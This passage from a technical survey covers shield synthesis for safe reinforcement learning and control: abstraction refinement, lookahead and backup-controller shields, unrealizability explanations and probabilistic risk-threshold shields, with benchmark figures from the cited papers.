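Combining shields avoids the need to prepare a separate one for every arrangement of obstacles. Even the coarsest grid has 400 cells for the robot's position, so that would mean solving 2^400 games. Corsi and colleagues' preparation took 3 minutes 12 seconds with cells 0.10 wide, 7 minutes 15 seconds with 0.08, and 19 minutes with 0.06. At runtime, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one.

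The paper reports no coverage or permissiveness for the three grids, so it is unclear whether the sixfold increase in preparation time improved either. The shield also treats everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle, which keeps the robot safe but restricts it further. In some simulations the robot got stuck.

### Fine cells only where coarse ones fail

Using one cell width everywhere is wasteful, since precision usually matters only near obstacles and at the edge of the safe set. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids, each with cells twice as wide as the next finer one. The controller also holds each input twice as long on each coarser grid, so that the system has time to leave the larger cells.

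Each round of the algorithm goes from the coarsest grid to the finest. On the coarsest grid, it makes one pass of the fixed-point computation. It treats the cells that fail as potentially lost, computes transitions for that area alone on the next finer grid, and repeats the check there. It discards only the cells that fail on the finest grid, and then starts the next round.

Making a single pass per grid lets coarse and fine cells support each other. A coarse cell may fail because one small part of it needs precise control. If finer cells cover that part, the next round counts the whole coarse cell as a safe destination again. An earlier version ran each grid to completion before moving on, so it could use coarse cells only if the controller could stay within them forever. On an example with circular motion around obstacles, that version used coarse cells in one small region, while the new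 one used them almost everywhere and ran twice as fast.

Hsu and colleagues prove that their controller covers at least all the states that the finest grid would cover on its own. They tested safety on a voltage converter whose current and voltage must each stay within a range 0.4 units wide. The finest grid has 640,000 cells. With six grids, cells from the two coarsest covered most of the safe set, and the computation was much faster than on the finest grid alone. Adding grids helped up to the seventh, beyond which the cells were too coarse to contribute.

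In a related test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles:

| Method | Computing transitions (s) | Solving the game (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest grid only | 2,590 | 818 | 3,408 |
| Three grids, all transitions computed in advance | 2,628 | 73 | 2,701 |
| Three grids, transitions computed when needed | 588 | 21 | 609 |

The gain depends on having open space. With 20 obstacles, the algorithm had to explore the whole state space on the finest grid and was slightly slower than the version that computes everything in advance.

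The coverage theorem applies to states, not actions. For each cell, the published algorithm picks one suitable input. A shield could keep all suitable inputs, but the controller always uses the coarsest cell available, and an input that is safe for a short time in a small cell may be unsafe for a longer time in a large one. On the converter's sixth grid, each input lasts 2 seconds, compared with 0.0625 seconds on the finest. The guarantee also holds only at the moments when the controller acts, which are further apart on the coarse grids.

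### Cells that follow the motion

Changing the shape of the grid cells can help more than making them smaller. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle and, if it starts outside, never hits it. On a grid of unit squares, however, every square contains some state whose path leads into an unsafe square, so the fixed-point computation ends with no safe cells. If the grid instead uses angle and distance from the centre, the point's path becomes a straight line along which the distance is constant. No safe cell then leads to an unsafe one, and the computation removes no cells.

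The program builds the shield on the transformed grid. To find the outcomes of a cell, it maps the cell back to the original state space, applies the system's motion there, and maps the result to the transformed space. A safe strategy on the transformed grid is provably safe for the original system too.

| System | Original variables | Transformed variables | Cells before and after | Time before and after |
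|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | position | angle, distance from centre | 176,400 and 27,300 | 161 s and 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | height, velocity | energy, velocity | 520,000 and 650 | 19 min and 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle, angular velocity | angle, corrected angular velocity | 900 and 400 | 0.51 s and 0.24 s |

For the satellite, the transformed shield is also more accurate, since the original one blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle. But the variables must be chosen well. Energy and velocity work well for a ball because its energy stays constant in free flight. Energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and with them the computation marks every cell unsafe.

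The pole had no obvious constant, so Brorholt and colleagues computed only three passes on a 20 × 20 grid, which was too coarse for a complete shield, and fitted a curve to the approximate boundary between "push left" and "push right". Measuring angular velocity relative to this curve flattened the boundary. As in the search for a good predicate, the coarse game supplies the shape of the groups, but here people interpreted the result and chose the formula.

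They matched the grids by eye so that the shields before and after looked similar, and noted that neither shield in a pair was more permissive than the other everywhere. Their learning experiments provide indirect evidence about freedom. An agent that had to fly the satellite to randomly placed destinations scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the transformed one. These scores also depend on how well the agent happened to learn, so they cannot replace a count of the allowed actions.

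### Merging cells after the game

Most cells of a fine grid are unnecessary once the safe actions are known. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes a shield on a grid chosen by the user, then merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger boxes. The merged shield allows the same actions as the original.

| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to compute (s) | Time to merge (s) |
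|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 | 53 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 | 21 |
| Random walk against a deadline | 40,000 | 60 | 82 | 1.5 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The states in each box have the same allowed actions, so by the argument about the tank's three groups, solving the game on the boxes would have been enough. A perfect refinement method could therefore have found the ball's shield with at most 2,972 groups instead of 1.43 million cells. Transforming the variables first gets closer to this ideal. With energy in place of height, the tool needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging left 79 boxes.

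Uppaal Coshy estimates transitions by simulating a few states from each cell, so it can miss rare outcomes. A missed outcome makes the shield look more permissive by letting it allow unsafe actions, so action permissiveness counts only truly safe pairs. There is strong statistical evidence, though not a proof, that the ball's shield works. The ball never came to rest in 10,000 simulated runs, which puts the probability of failure in a run below 0.053 percent with 99 percent confidence.

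### When to stop refining

The user of Uppaal Coshy sets the grid, Corsi and colleagues try three fixed grids, and Hsu and colleagues stop at a finest grid chosen in advance. None of these methods refines the grid until the shield is permissive enough.

The three-valued algorithm already computes what such a rule would need. P, the set of groups not proven losing, contains every winning state, so the share of its states that are proven winning is a lower bound on state coverage. The lower bound for actions is the number of pairs whose outcomes all lie in proven winning groups, divided by the number whose outcomes all lie in P. In the car game, these bounds change as follows.

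| Splits | Guaranteed state coverage | True state coverage | Guaranteed action permissiveness | True action permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 56% | 38 of 85 (45%) | 50% |
| 1 | 29 of 39 (74%) | 81% | 61 of 82 (74%) | 80% |
| 2 | 36 of 36 (100%) | 100% | 76 of 76 (100%) | 100% |

A user could ask for 70 percent and stop after one split, without knowing the true winning set. On a continuous system, the rule would use volumes instead of counts. It would need a second, optimistic computation, which most grid tools do not perform. Refinement under this rule could also run forever, as in the game where b decides whether x rises or falls, because the undetermined states with b = 1 would keep the bound low.

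Control theorists use similar stopping rules when computing sets in which a controller can keep a system despite disturbances. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) first computes outer approximations, which contain every winning state but are not safe to use for control. A modified computation with its own stopping test then produces an inner set in which a controller can keep the system. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) lets the outer set extend beyond the safe set by at most a user-chosen distance δ.

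*Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) shows that, with a suitable precision, an empty result proves that the controller has no set in which it could stay safe with a given margin. Refining further could therefore at best find a very fragile shield. Decreasing the precision step by step can also give an estimate of that margin.

*Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers* (2021) comes closest to shield synthesis. It turns the inner and outer sets into controllers that allow a set of inputs in each state. As the tolerances shrink, the outer set converges to the largest one. But the tolerances only limit distances between sets of states, and even a small distance can leave many actions blocked. For example, excluding a strip one centimetre wide hardly affects a robot in an open hall but can stop it from going through a doorway.

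## What a shield does with undetermined states

A shield may have to start operating before refinement finishes, because the loop ran out of time or would never end. Each proven winning state has an action that leads only to proven winning states, so these states cause no difficulty. The shield needs a further rule for undetermined states if a play starts in one or the agent can move into one.

In the example of the car driving towards a wall, the algorithm starts with a single group of states. After one split, it has proved that the (distance, speed) states (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3) are lost, but has not determined the other 37. Of these, 36 are winning and only (2, 3) is lost.

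### Blocking or allowing undetermined states

The strictest rule allows an action only if all its outcomes are proven winning. If the play starts in a proven winning state and the model includes every outcome that can really occur, the play stays in proven winning states forever and the shield always has at least one action to allow. Uppaal Coshy, the grid tool of Brorholt and colleagues, follows this rule and permits only actions that lead to cells in its computed safe set.

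At this stage of the car game, no state is proven winning, so the shield allows none of the 76 safe actions. A car at speed 3 keeps moving even when the shield blocks every action, and the rule does not determine what the car should do instead.

The opposite rule blocks an action only if it could lead to a bad or proven losing state. This shield never blocks a safe action, because a safe action leads only to winning states and the algorithm never proves a winning state losing. But it does not guarantee safety. In the 36 winning states of the car game, it allows 78 actions, two of which are unsafe. Both occur at distance 5, where holding speed 3 or accelerating from 2 to 3 leads to (2, 3). From there, braking to speed 2 leads to (0, 2), which is proven losing, and holding speed 3 crashes the car at once. The shield blocks both of these actions, but the crash is already unavoidable.

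### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A shield can also look ahead H steps from the current state. It then allows an action only if the controller can avoid bad states for all H steps, counting the action itself as the first, whatever the environment does.

In the car game, holding speed 3 at distance 5 passes a lookahead of two steps, since the car reaches (2, 3) and can then brake to (0, 2) without a crash. The car must hit the wall in the third step because it cannot go slower than speed 1. A lookahead of three steps therefore blocks the action, and three steps are enough for every state of this car. If the top speed were 4, a car that held speed 4 at distance 9 and then braked as hard as possible would crash in the fourth step. In general, a car with top speed v needs a lookahead of v steps.

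If a shield that looks ahead H steps allows an action, the controller can avoid bad states for those H steps, but at the next step there may be no action the shield can allow. Lookahead is exact if H is larger than the number of passes in which the fixed-point computation removes states. For the car, that number is two. A designer can sometimes estimate it from physics, for example from the time a car needs to stop, but otherwise has to solve the game to find it.

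*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) uses lookahead for games that have an emulator but no available model. It defines 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not overheating a gun, and checks them on trained agents. All the agents violated 24 of the properties. The shield simulates paths from the current state and, among the actions that begin a safe path of H steps, chooses the one the agent ranks highest. If no such path exists, it keeps the agent's original choice. The shield is therefore guaranteed to begin a safe path of H steps whenever one exists, provided that the emulator matches the game.

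With a lookahead of five steps, the two agents that Giacobbe and Kroening shielded satisfied every property whose violations could be averted within the last ten frames, such as not overheating a gun, which only requires the agent to stop firing. The shield could not help with dangers that begin much earlier. For one agent, 26 properties failed in every run with or without the shield, and for the other, 21 did. In the game Bowling, an agent misses all the pins because of a throw hundreds of frames earlier. A lookahead that long is impractical because the number of paths can grow exponentially with its length. With Atari's 18 actions, even five steps can produce 1.9 million paths, though the shield usually examines far fewer because it tries the agent's own plan first.

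*Latent shielding* and similar methods simulate the future in a learned model, which takes less computation. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step, but the shield's reliability then depends on what it has learned.

### Growing a safe set from a known one

Designers often know a small set of states in which the controller can stay forever, such as those where a car is at rest. A program can start from this set and repeatedly add every safe state from which the controller can force the next state into the set. For the car, the first pass adds all states with speed 1, the second adds those with speed 2 and a distance of at least 1, and the third adds those with speed 3 and a distance of at least 3.

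| Passes | States in the set | Share of winning states | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 28% | 10 of 76 |
| 1 | 20 | 56% | 38 of 76 |
| 2 | 29 | 81% | 61 of 76 |
| 3 | 36 | 100% | 76 of 76 |

Every row describes a correct shield. If the controller can stay in the first set forever, it can also stay in every later one, since each added state has an action that leads into the previous set. This is not guaranteed for the computation that starts from all safe states and removes some. Its intermediate set of 37 states contains a lost state, and a shield that treats this set as safe lets the car crash.

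Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, call the two directions inside-out and outside-in. They study linear systems with disturbances, where either computation may run forever. The inside-out computation is an anytime algorithm, so a user can stop it after any pass and use the result.

Growth can also stall before it reaches all winning states. In one of Liu and Ozay's examples, with concrete numbers, a quantity x halves in each step, the controller adds any amount from −1 to 1, a disturbance adds any amount from −2 to 2, and x must stay between −10 and 10. The controller can keep x between −2 and 2 forever, but growth from this set adds nothing. If x is greater than 2, halving it and subtracting 1 leaves a positive remainder, and the disturbance can push the result above 2. If the program starts with the range from −3 to 3 instead, the range grows to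 ±4, then ±6, then ±10, the whole safe range.

Liu and Ozay prove that the set grows toward the largest possible set at an exponential rate if the starting set lies strictly inside one of the later sets. They assume that the starting set, the safe set and the disturbances are convex and bounded. For a finite game, the corresponding condition is that the controller can force the play back into the known set from every winning state. The car meets this condition because a driver in any winning state can brake to a stop. If the known set were a garage, a vehicle that could circle safely forever but never return to the garage would not meet it.

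Growth fits three-valued refinement well because it amounts to solving a reachability game whose target is the known safe set. If the algorithm starts with the cars at rest as the target and all moving cars in one group, it needs three splits and proves 10, 20, 29 and then 36 states winning. The safety version needs only two splits but proves nothing until the second. Walker and Ryzhyk tested refinement for reachability only on drivers, not on shields.

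### Backup controllers

A shield can also test at runtime whether a state belongs to such a set, without storing the set. The test requires a backup controller, a simple strategy that brings the system back to a known safe set.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can take the system from there to the known safe set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. When the agent chooses an action, the shield simulates it, then simulates the backup controller from the next state. If that state is recoverable, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it executes the backup controller's action.

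Bastani proves that checking N steps ahead is enough to keep every play that starts in the known safe set safe forever, assuming that the system is deterministic and the simulation is exact. The proof shows that the current state is always recoverable. If the shield lets an action through, it has just checked that the next state is recoverable. If it uses the backup controller, the system moves one step along a path that leads to the known safe set, so the next state is recoverable too.

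In the car game, the known safe set contains the states where the car is at rest, and the backup controller brakes. Holding speed 3 at distance 5 leads to (2, 3), where the car hits the wall even if it brakes, so the shield brakes immediately and the car moves to (3, 2). Holding speed 3 at distance 6 leads to (3, 3). The shield allows this because the car can then slow to 2, 1 and 0 and stop right at the wall. If the backup controller may use up to k braking steps, the recoverable states are exactly those that growth finds in k passes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off between computing a larger safe set in advance and running a longer simulation at runtime.

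If refinement has stopped early, the proven winning states can serve as the known safe set. The agent may then enter an undetermined state if the backup controller can bring it back to that set. In a game with an environment, the check has to cover all the environment's replies. Suppose only levels 4 to 7 of the nine-level tank have been proved safe, and the backup controller opens the valve at level 5 or below and closes it above. If the agent tries to open the valve at level 7, the tank can reach level 8 or 9. Closing the valve leads from 8 to 6 or 7, and from 9 to 7 or 8, so the backup controller returns the tank to a proven level in at most two steps. The shield can therefore allow the action even though levels 8 and 9 are undetermined.

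The method requires a backup controller and a set of states in which it works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for instance, assumes that both are available. The quality of the backup controller also limits what the agent can do. Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. A shield that could only hold the pole steady kept it upright, but the cart hardly moved because the agent could never leave the set of balanced states. With a learned controller that could return the pole to balance, the cart travelled further, though not as far as without a shield. When runs were five times longer than in training, the unshielded agent was almost never safe, while both shields kept the pole within its limits throughout. The formal guarantee does not strictly apply to this experiment,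 because the calculation of the safe set used an approximation of the cart's motion.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another drawback. The shield judges an action by whether the backup manoeuvre would work, even if the agent's own plan is safe. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and the agent intends to change lanes. If it is too late to stop in the current lane, a shield with a braking backup intervenes, although the lane change would have been safe.

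*Gatekeeper*, a related method, reduces this problem by considering several times to switch to the backup controller. In the example, braking one moment from now would fail, but braking after the lane change would succeed, so gatekeeper lets the agent continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the agent's command unchanged in every state where Bastani's method does, and possibly in more. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that a plan that passes the check is safe for all future time. The system must follow that plan, including the switch to the backup controller, unless a new plan passes first.

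A backup controller also leaves the agent less choice than an ordinary shield, because it replaces a rejected action with one specific action. If there are only a few actions, the shield can run the check on each and give the agent those that pass.

### Refining only where the agent is heading

A shield can also compute missing verdicts while the system is running. At (5, 3) the driver's two options lead to (3, 2) and (2, 3), so the shield needs verdicts on two states instead of 37. A short search shows that the car can stop from (3, 2) but not from (2, 3), so the shield allows only braking. The search can end as soon as it reaches states that already have a verdict.

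In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute shields at runtime for agents that make decisions only occasionally. A robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. As the robot approaches, the shield analyses the actions available at the crossing for every position that other moving agents might have reached by then. If one of those agents makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can repeat the analysis with fewer possibilities.

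Their test case was a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake has to avoid the other's body and its own. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, each of the 200 measured computations took at most a second. With 20 steps, the slowest took about three seconds, and with nearly 30 it took minutes. Computing a shield in advance for a similar game, with a lookahead of ten steps, had taken about six hours. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a lookahead longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. As with any fixed lookahead, an agent can still end up in a situation where every action is dangerous.

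The answer may also come too late, since the method has no upper limit on computing time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict it to tasks in which the agent can wait. Waiting must also be safe, as it is for a robot standing in an empty corridor but not for a car at speed 3. Bastani's method handles delays better because the shield already has a safe action available. If the check takes too long, the shield treats the next state as not recoverable and uses the backup controller, which is safe because the shield has established that the current state is recoverable.

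Letting the agent's action through before the shield has determined whether it is safe would be riskier, especially if the agent trained with a shield. In one Snake experiment, an agent trained with an ordinary shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield and 698 without it. An agent trained without a shield won 870 without one. Penalising the learner for each blocked action reduced this gap but did not close it.

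Bastani, Giacobbe and Kroening, and Könighofer and colleagues tested their methods on concrete models or emulators. None started with the undetermined groups of an unfinished abstraction, so their experiments do not show how well the methods would work on such groups, or how quickly a refinement loop could settle one at runtime.

### When no action is left

A shield that only allows moves into proven winning states never runs out of actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield realizable if an agent that has obeyed it so far can always continue to obey it. The paper proves this property for shields built on a finite abstraction of a system with uncertain transition probabilities. Shields that use a fixed lookahead or allow undetermined states lack this property, so they need a rule for when they would block every action.

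Giacobbe and Kroening let the agent's choice through when a state is undetermined. The probabilistic Snake shield always allows the least risky action. Both rules keep the system running without making it safe.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tested a shield that allows every action once no permitted action is left. The controller in its example must pump water out of a mine when the water is high, but must not pump when there is methane, which could explode. The shield's specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. This held during training, and the shield satisfied both rules in every run. In deployment they did occur together, so the rules conflicted and the shield failed in every run.

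Georgescu and colleagues' system pauses the agent when it observes a violated assumption, then weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no shield exists for the weakened assumptions, it uses the environment's counterstrategy to weaken the requirements as well, and then computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification has a shield and that the current state is in its winning set. In the experiment, the repaired shield complied with the new rules in every run, but those rules are weaker, so the mine may stay flooded while there is methane. The proof also does not cover what happens to a moving system during the pause.

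### When synthesis reports that no shield exists

The algorithm may also report that no shield exists. This can mean either that the environment can force a violation or that the abstraction is too coarse. The designer has to know which, because the first requires changing the specification or the system, while the second only requires more refinement.

If an analysis with three verdicts proves the initial state losing, no shield exists from there, because that verdict comes from an abstraction that favours the controller. If the initial state is undetermined, the algorithm has not proved that a shield is impossible and should refine further. Many grid tools use only an abstraction that favours the environment, so their failure shows only that no shield exists on that grid.

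A concrete counterstrategy also settles the question. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for one short enough for a designer to understand. In the earlier example with integers x and y, the explanation is that the environment plays 1 and then 2, leaving no possible y in the second step.

To find such an explanation, the method writes out the specification for k steps and asks a solver whether there are numbers x for these steps such that every choice of y violates the specification. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds such numbers or reaches a limit. Here one step is not enough, and two steps give the numbers 1 and 2.

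Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation unconditional because the environment's moves are fixed in advance. In other games the environment has to react to the controller. Suppose x = 7 means that a negative y must be followed by a y above 9, and any other y by a y of at most 9. Suppose also that x = 10 requires y to be below 10, and x = 18 requires y to be above 18. The environment plays 7, then 10 if the controller replies with a negative y and 18 otherwise. In both cases the controller has no valid y left. To find such conditional explanations, the solver's query has to alternate between the players, so that each x may depend on the earlier values of y.

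If the method finds an explanation, no shield exists for the specification. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that every safety specification without a shield has a conditional explanation of some finite length, but it may not have an unconditional one. If the search reaches its limit without finding an explanation, the result is "uncertain", and the designer still does not know whether a shield exists.

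The solver can work on the numbers directly or on a Boolean version of the specification. For the Boolean version, Rodríguez and colleagues use the abstraction by Rodríguez and Sánchez, which cannot cause a false defeat. They prove that an explanation of length k exists in the Boolean version exactly when one exists in the numeric version. The program then translates the Boolean moves back into numbers. An abstraction that can cause false defeats could produce an explanation that no real environment could carry out, so the designer would first have to check it on the concrete system.

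On the benchmarks, the Boolean method took 8 to 14 seconds to search for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps, plus up to 7 seconds to build the abstraction. A 10-step search for conditional explanations took at least 341 seconds on every benchmark, and many 20-step searches did not finish.

Explanations can also show what to change in a specification. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. In one explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the assumed wind is too strong for it. In another, the wind pushes the drone one way and later pushes harder the other way. If such a reversal is unrealistic, the designer can rule it out in the specification and try again. The study did not measure whether explanations help designers repair specifications, and the method does not yet handle specifications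 that carry richer data from one step to the next.

For continuous systems, a concrete counterstrategy may be hard to find, but an empty result can still prove that no shield has a given safety margin, as with the switched systems in the previous section. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) gives the same guarantee for a class of nonlinear systems, with an algorithm that always terminates. An empty result is final unless the designer would accept a smaller margin.

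## Undetermined verdicts when outcomes are random

The environment in a safety game always picks the worst possible outcome. This assumption can be far too strict when outcomes are random. A robot on a wet floor might slip into a wall once in a million steps, and a shield that treats the slip as an opponent's move has to forbid every route along the wall.

A Markov decision process describes such a system. It has states and actions like a safety game, but for every state q and action a it gives a probability P(q, a, q′) for each possible next state q′. The risk of a state is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that the controller can achieve from there. Bad states have risk 1, and the risk of any other state is the smallest solution of

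risk(q) = minₐ Σ P(q, a, q′) · risk(q′),

where the sum runs over all next states q′. The risk of a single action is the sum for that action.

If the designer tolerates no risk, the probabilities do not matter. A play that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the whole sequence has positive probability. The states with risk 0 are therefore exactly the winning set of the safety game in which an opponent picks the outcomes, and all the earlier methods apply. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca let an adversary resolve the random choices, and they note that their results still hold when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

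### Shields with a risk threshold

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shield that tolerates some risk. In each state, the shield allows action a if δ · risk(a) is at most the risk of the safest action. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The threshold is relative because an absolute limit could block every action in a state where all of them are dangerous.

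Over unlimited time, even a small risk per step can make failure certain. Suppose the level in the three-level tank changes by 1 or 2 with equal probability. At level 2, either valve setting causes failure with probability 1/2, and the tank keeps returning to level 2 until it fails, so the risk of eventual failure is 1 from every level. To avoid this problem, Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead.

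Tests of the shield used Pac-Man, where an agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its training games with the shield and 4 percent without it. With three ghosts, it won 7 percent with the shield and 1 percent without it. With four, it never won, because ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded.

### Risk as an interval

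An abstraction usually cannot determine a state's exact risk. Suppose the three-level tank has to stay safe for only two rounds, and the state includes the number of rounds left. With one round left, the risk is 0 at levels 1 and 3 and ½ at level 2. With two rounds left, the risk is still ½ at level 2, but it is ¼ at levels 1 and 3 because the safe valve setting leads to level 2 half the time.

We now put the three levels into one group for each number of rounds left. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse such a grouping as a game with two players and chance. One player, whom we call the selector, picks a concrete state from the current group. The controller then picks an action available in that state, and chance determines the next group. The selector represents the imprecision of the abstraction,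 and the controller makes the choices that exist in the original model.

The game gives a lower bound on the risk if the selector helps the controller and an upper bound if the selector works against it. In the tank, a helpful selector picks level 1 or 3 in both rounds, so the lower bound is 0. A hostile selector picks level 2 both times. The tank then fails with probability ½ in the first round and, if it survives, with probability ½ in the second, so the upper bound is ½ + ½ · ½ = ¾.

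If the designer sets a risk threshold of 0.3, the interval from 0 to ¾ is too wide to show whether the group is acceptable. A group is proven winning if its upper bound is at most the threshold, proven losing if its lower bound is above the threshold, and undetermined otherwise. With a threshold of 0, these verdicts match those of the three-valued algorithm, because the upper bound is 0 exactly in the groups of M and the lower bound is 0 exactly in the groups of P.

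The two players have to remain separate. If one player made both choices, that player could also close the valve at level 1 and empty the tank at once, so the interval would run from 0 to 1. In an example by Kattenbelt and colleagues, the true minimum probability is 0.15. Their game gives an interval from 0 to 0.5, while an abstraction that merges the players gives 0 to 1.

### Splitting where the bounds disagree

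When the two bounds of a group differ, Kattenbelt and colleagues compare the states that the helpful and hostile selectors choose. They prove that the choices differ in at least one group, and they split that group into the states the helpful selector chooses, the states the hostile selector chooses, and the rest. In the tank, the helpful selector chooses levels 1 and 3 and the hostile one chooses level 2, so the new groups are {1, 3} and {2}. In the next game, the risk with two rounds left is exactly ¼ for {1, 3} and ½ for {2}. With a threshold of 0.3, {1, 3} is proven winning and {2} is proven losing.

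The old bounds were too wide because the selector made impossible choices. The hostile selector chose level 2 twice in a row, but the real tank is never at level 2 in two consecutive rounds. The helpful selector avoided level 2 in the second round, although the real tank reaches it half the time. These two strategies play the role of a spurious counterexample.

The loop always terminates on a finite model. On an infinite model, it terminates if the states can be grouped into finitely many classes such that states in the same class have the same probabilistic behaviour, a condition similar to having a finite region algebra.

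The splitting rule has two versions. The strategy-based version compares one optimal strategy for each bound, and the value-based version compares all optimal strategies. The table shows the largest model from each of three case studies by Kattenbelt and colleagues, refined until the relative difference between the bounds for the initial state was below 0.0001.

| Model | States | Groups, strategy-based | Time (s) | Groups, value-based | Time (s) |
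|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf network set-up | 2,092,513 | 1,720 | 4,293 | 855 | 3,300 |
| FireWire leader election | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 | 5,572 | 7,681 |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 9,987 | 39,803 | 4,144 | 34,133 |

The value-based rule gave smaller abstractions, but for FireWire it took nine times as long. The prototype built the full model before abstracting it, so these results show that small abstractions exist but don't show that the loop can handle models too large to build. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a similar loop in a widely available tool.

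A shield needs a verdict for every state it might reach, but not such precise bounds. Refinement of a group can stop once the threshold is outside the group's interval, so only groups whose risk is close to the threshold need much refinement. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) applies a similar idea to continuous systems with random disturbances. Its loop solves a probabilistic game, finds the undecided states, and uses the system's equations of motion to split only those regions.

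### What counts as a counterexample

In a system with random outcomes, a single path to a bad state rarely proves that the risk is too high, because it accounts for only part of the probability. *Counterexample-guided Planning* uses a whole environment strategy as its counterexample. The strategy keeps the controller's reward below its target. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a strategy that depends only on the current state is enough, so a finite graph can represent it. Safety fits their setting if every step in a safe state earns 1 and a play that turns bad earns 0 from then on. The average reward is then the probability of staying safe forever.

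Their loop splits environment groups, as in the earlier average-reward example, and also separates the members of a controller group that can move to a higher-valued group from those that cannot. It never groups the states where chance moves, so many states remain separate if every action has a random outcome. Kattenbelt and colleagues instead merge states whose actions lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

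*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) studies properties that every strategy must satisfy, including properties with nested statements about probabilities. Sets of paths, trees and Markov chains (models with chance but no choices) each cannot serve as counterexamples for some violations. The paper instead uses a small Markov decision process that violates the property, together with a relation that matches its states to those of the abstract model. This counterexample is genuine only if the original system can reproduce it under the same matching. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one from which nothing can be removed.

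### Why a limit on each action does not limit the whole run

A threshold shield can be unsafe even when the risks are computed exactly. Each action's risk is computed assuming that the controller takes the safest actions afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The last step always fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the designer accepts a total risk of 0.2. One risky action gives a total of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within the limit, but two give 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A threshold shield with δ = 0.5 allows both because, counting the last step, each is less than twice as risky as the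 safe alternative. An absolute limit of 0.2 on each action also allows both. A correct shield has to remember whether the agent has already taken a risk.

Memory solves this example but not the general problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe action and one that is certain to fail, and the designer accepts a risk of 0.5. An agent that takes the failing action in only one room is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. In the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If it blocks the failing action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable agent, and if it blocks it in neither, it is unsafe.

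Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. The guarantee that every safety game has a maximally permissive winning strategy therefore does not extend to positive risk limits.

They propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not visit. It allows every safe agent but also some unsafe ones, including the one that fails in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It is always safe, but in their tests it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

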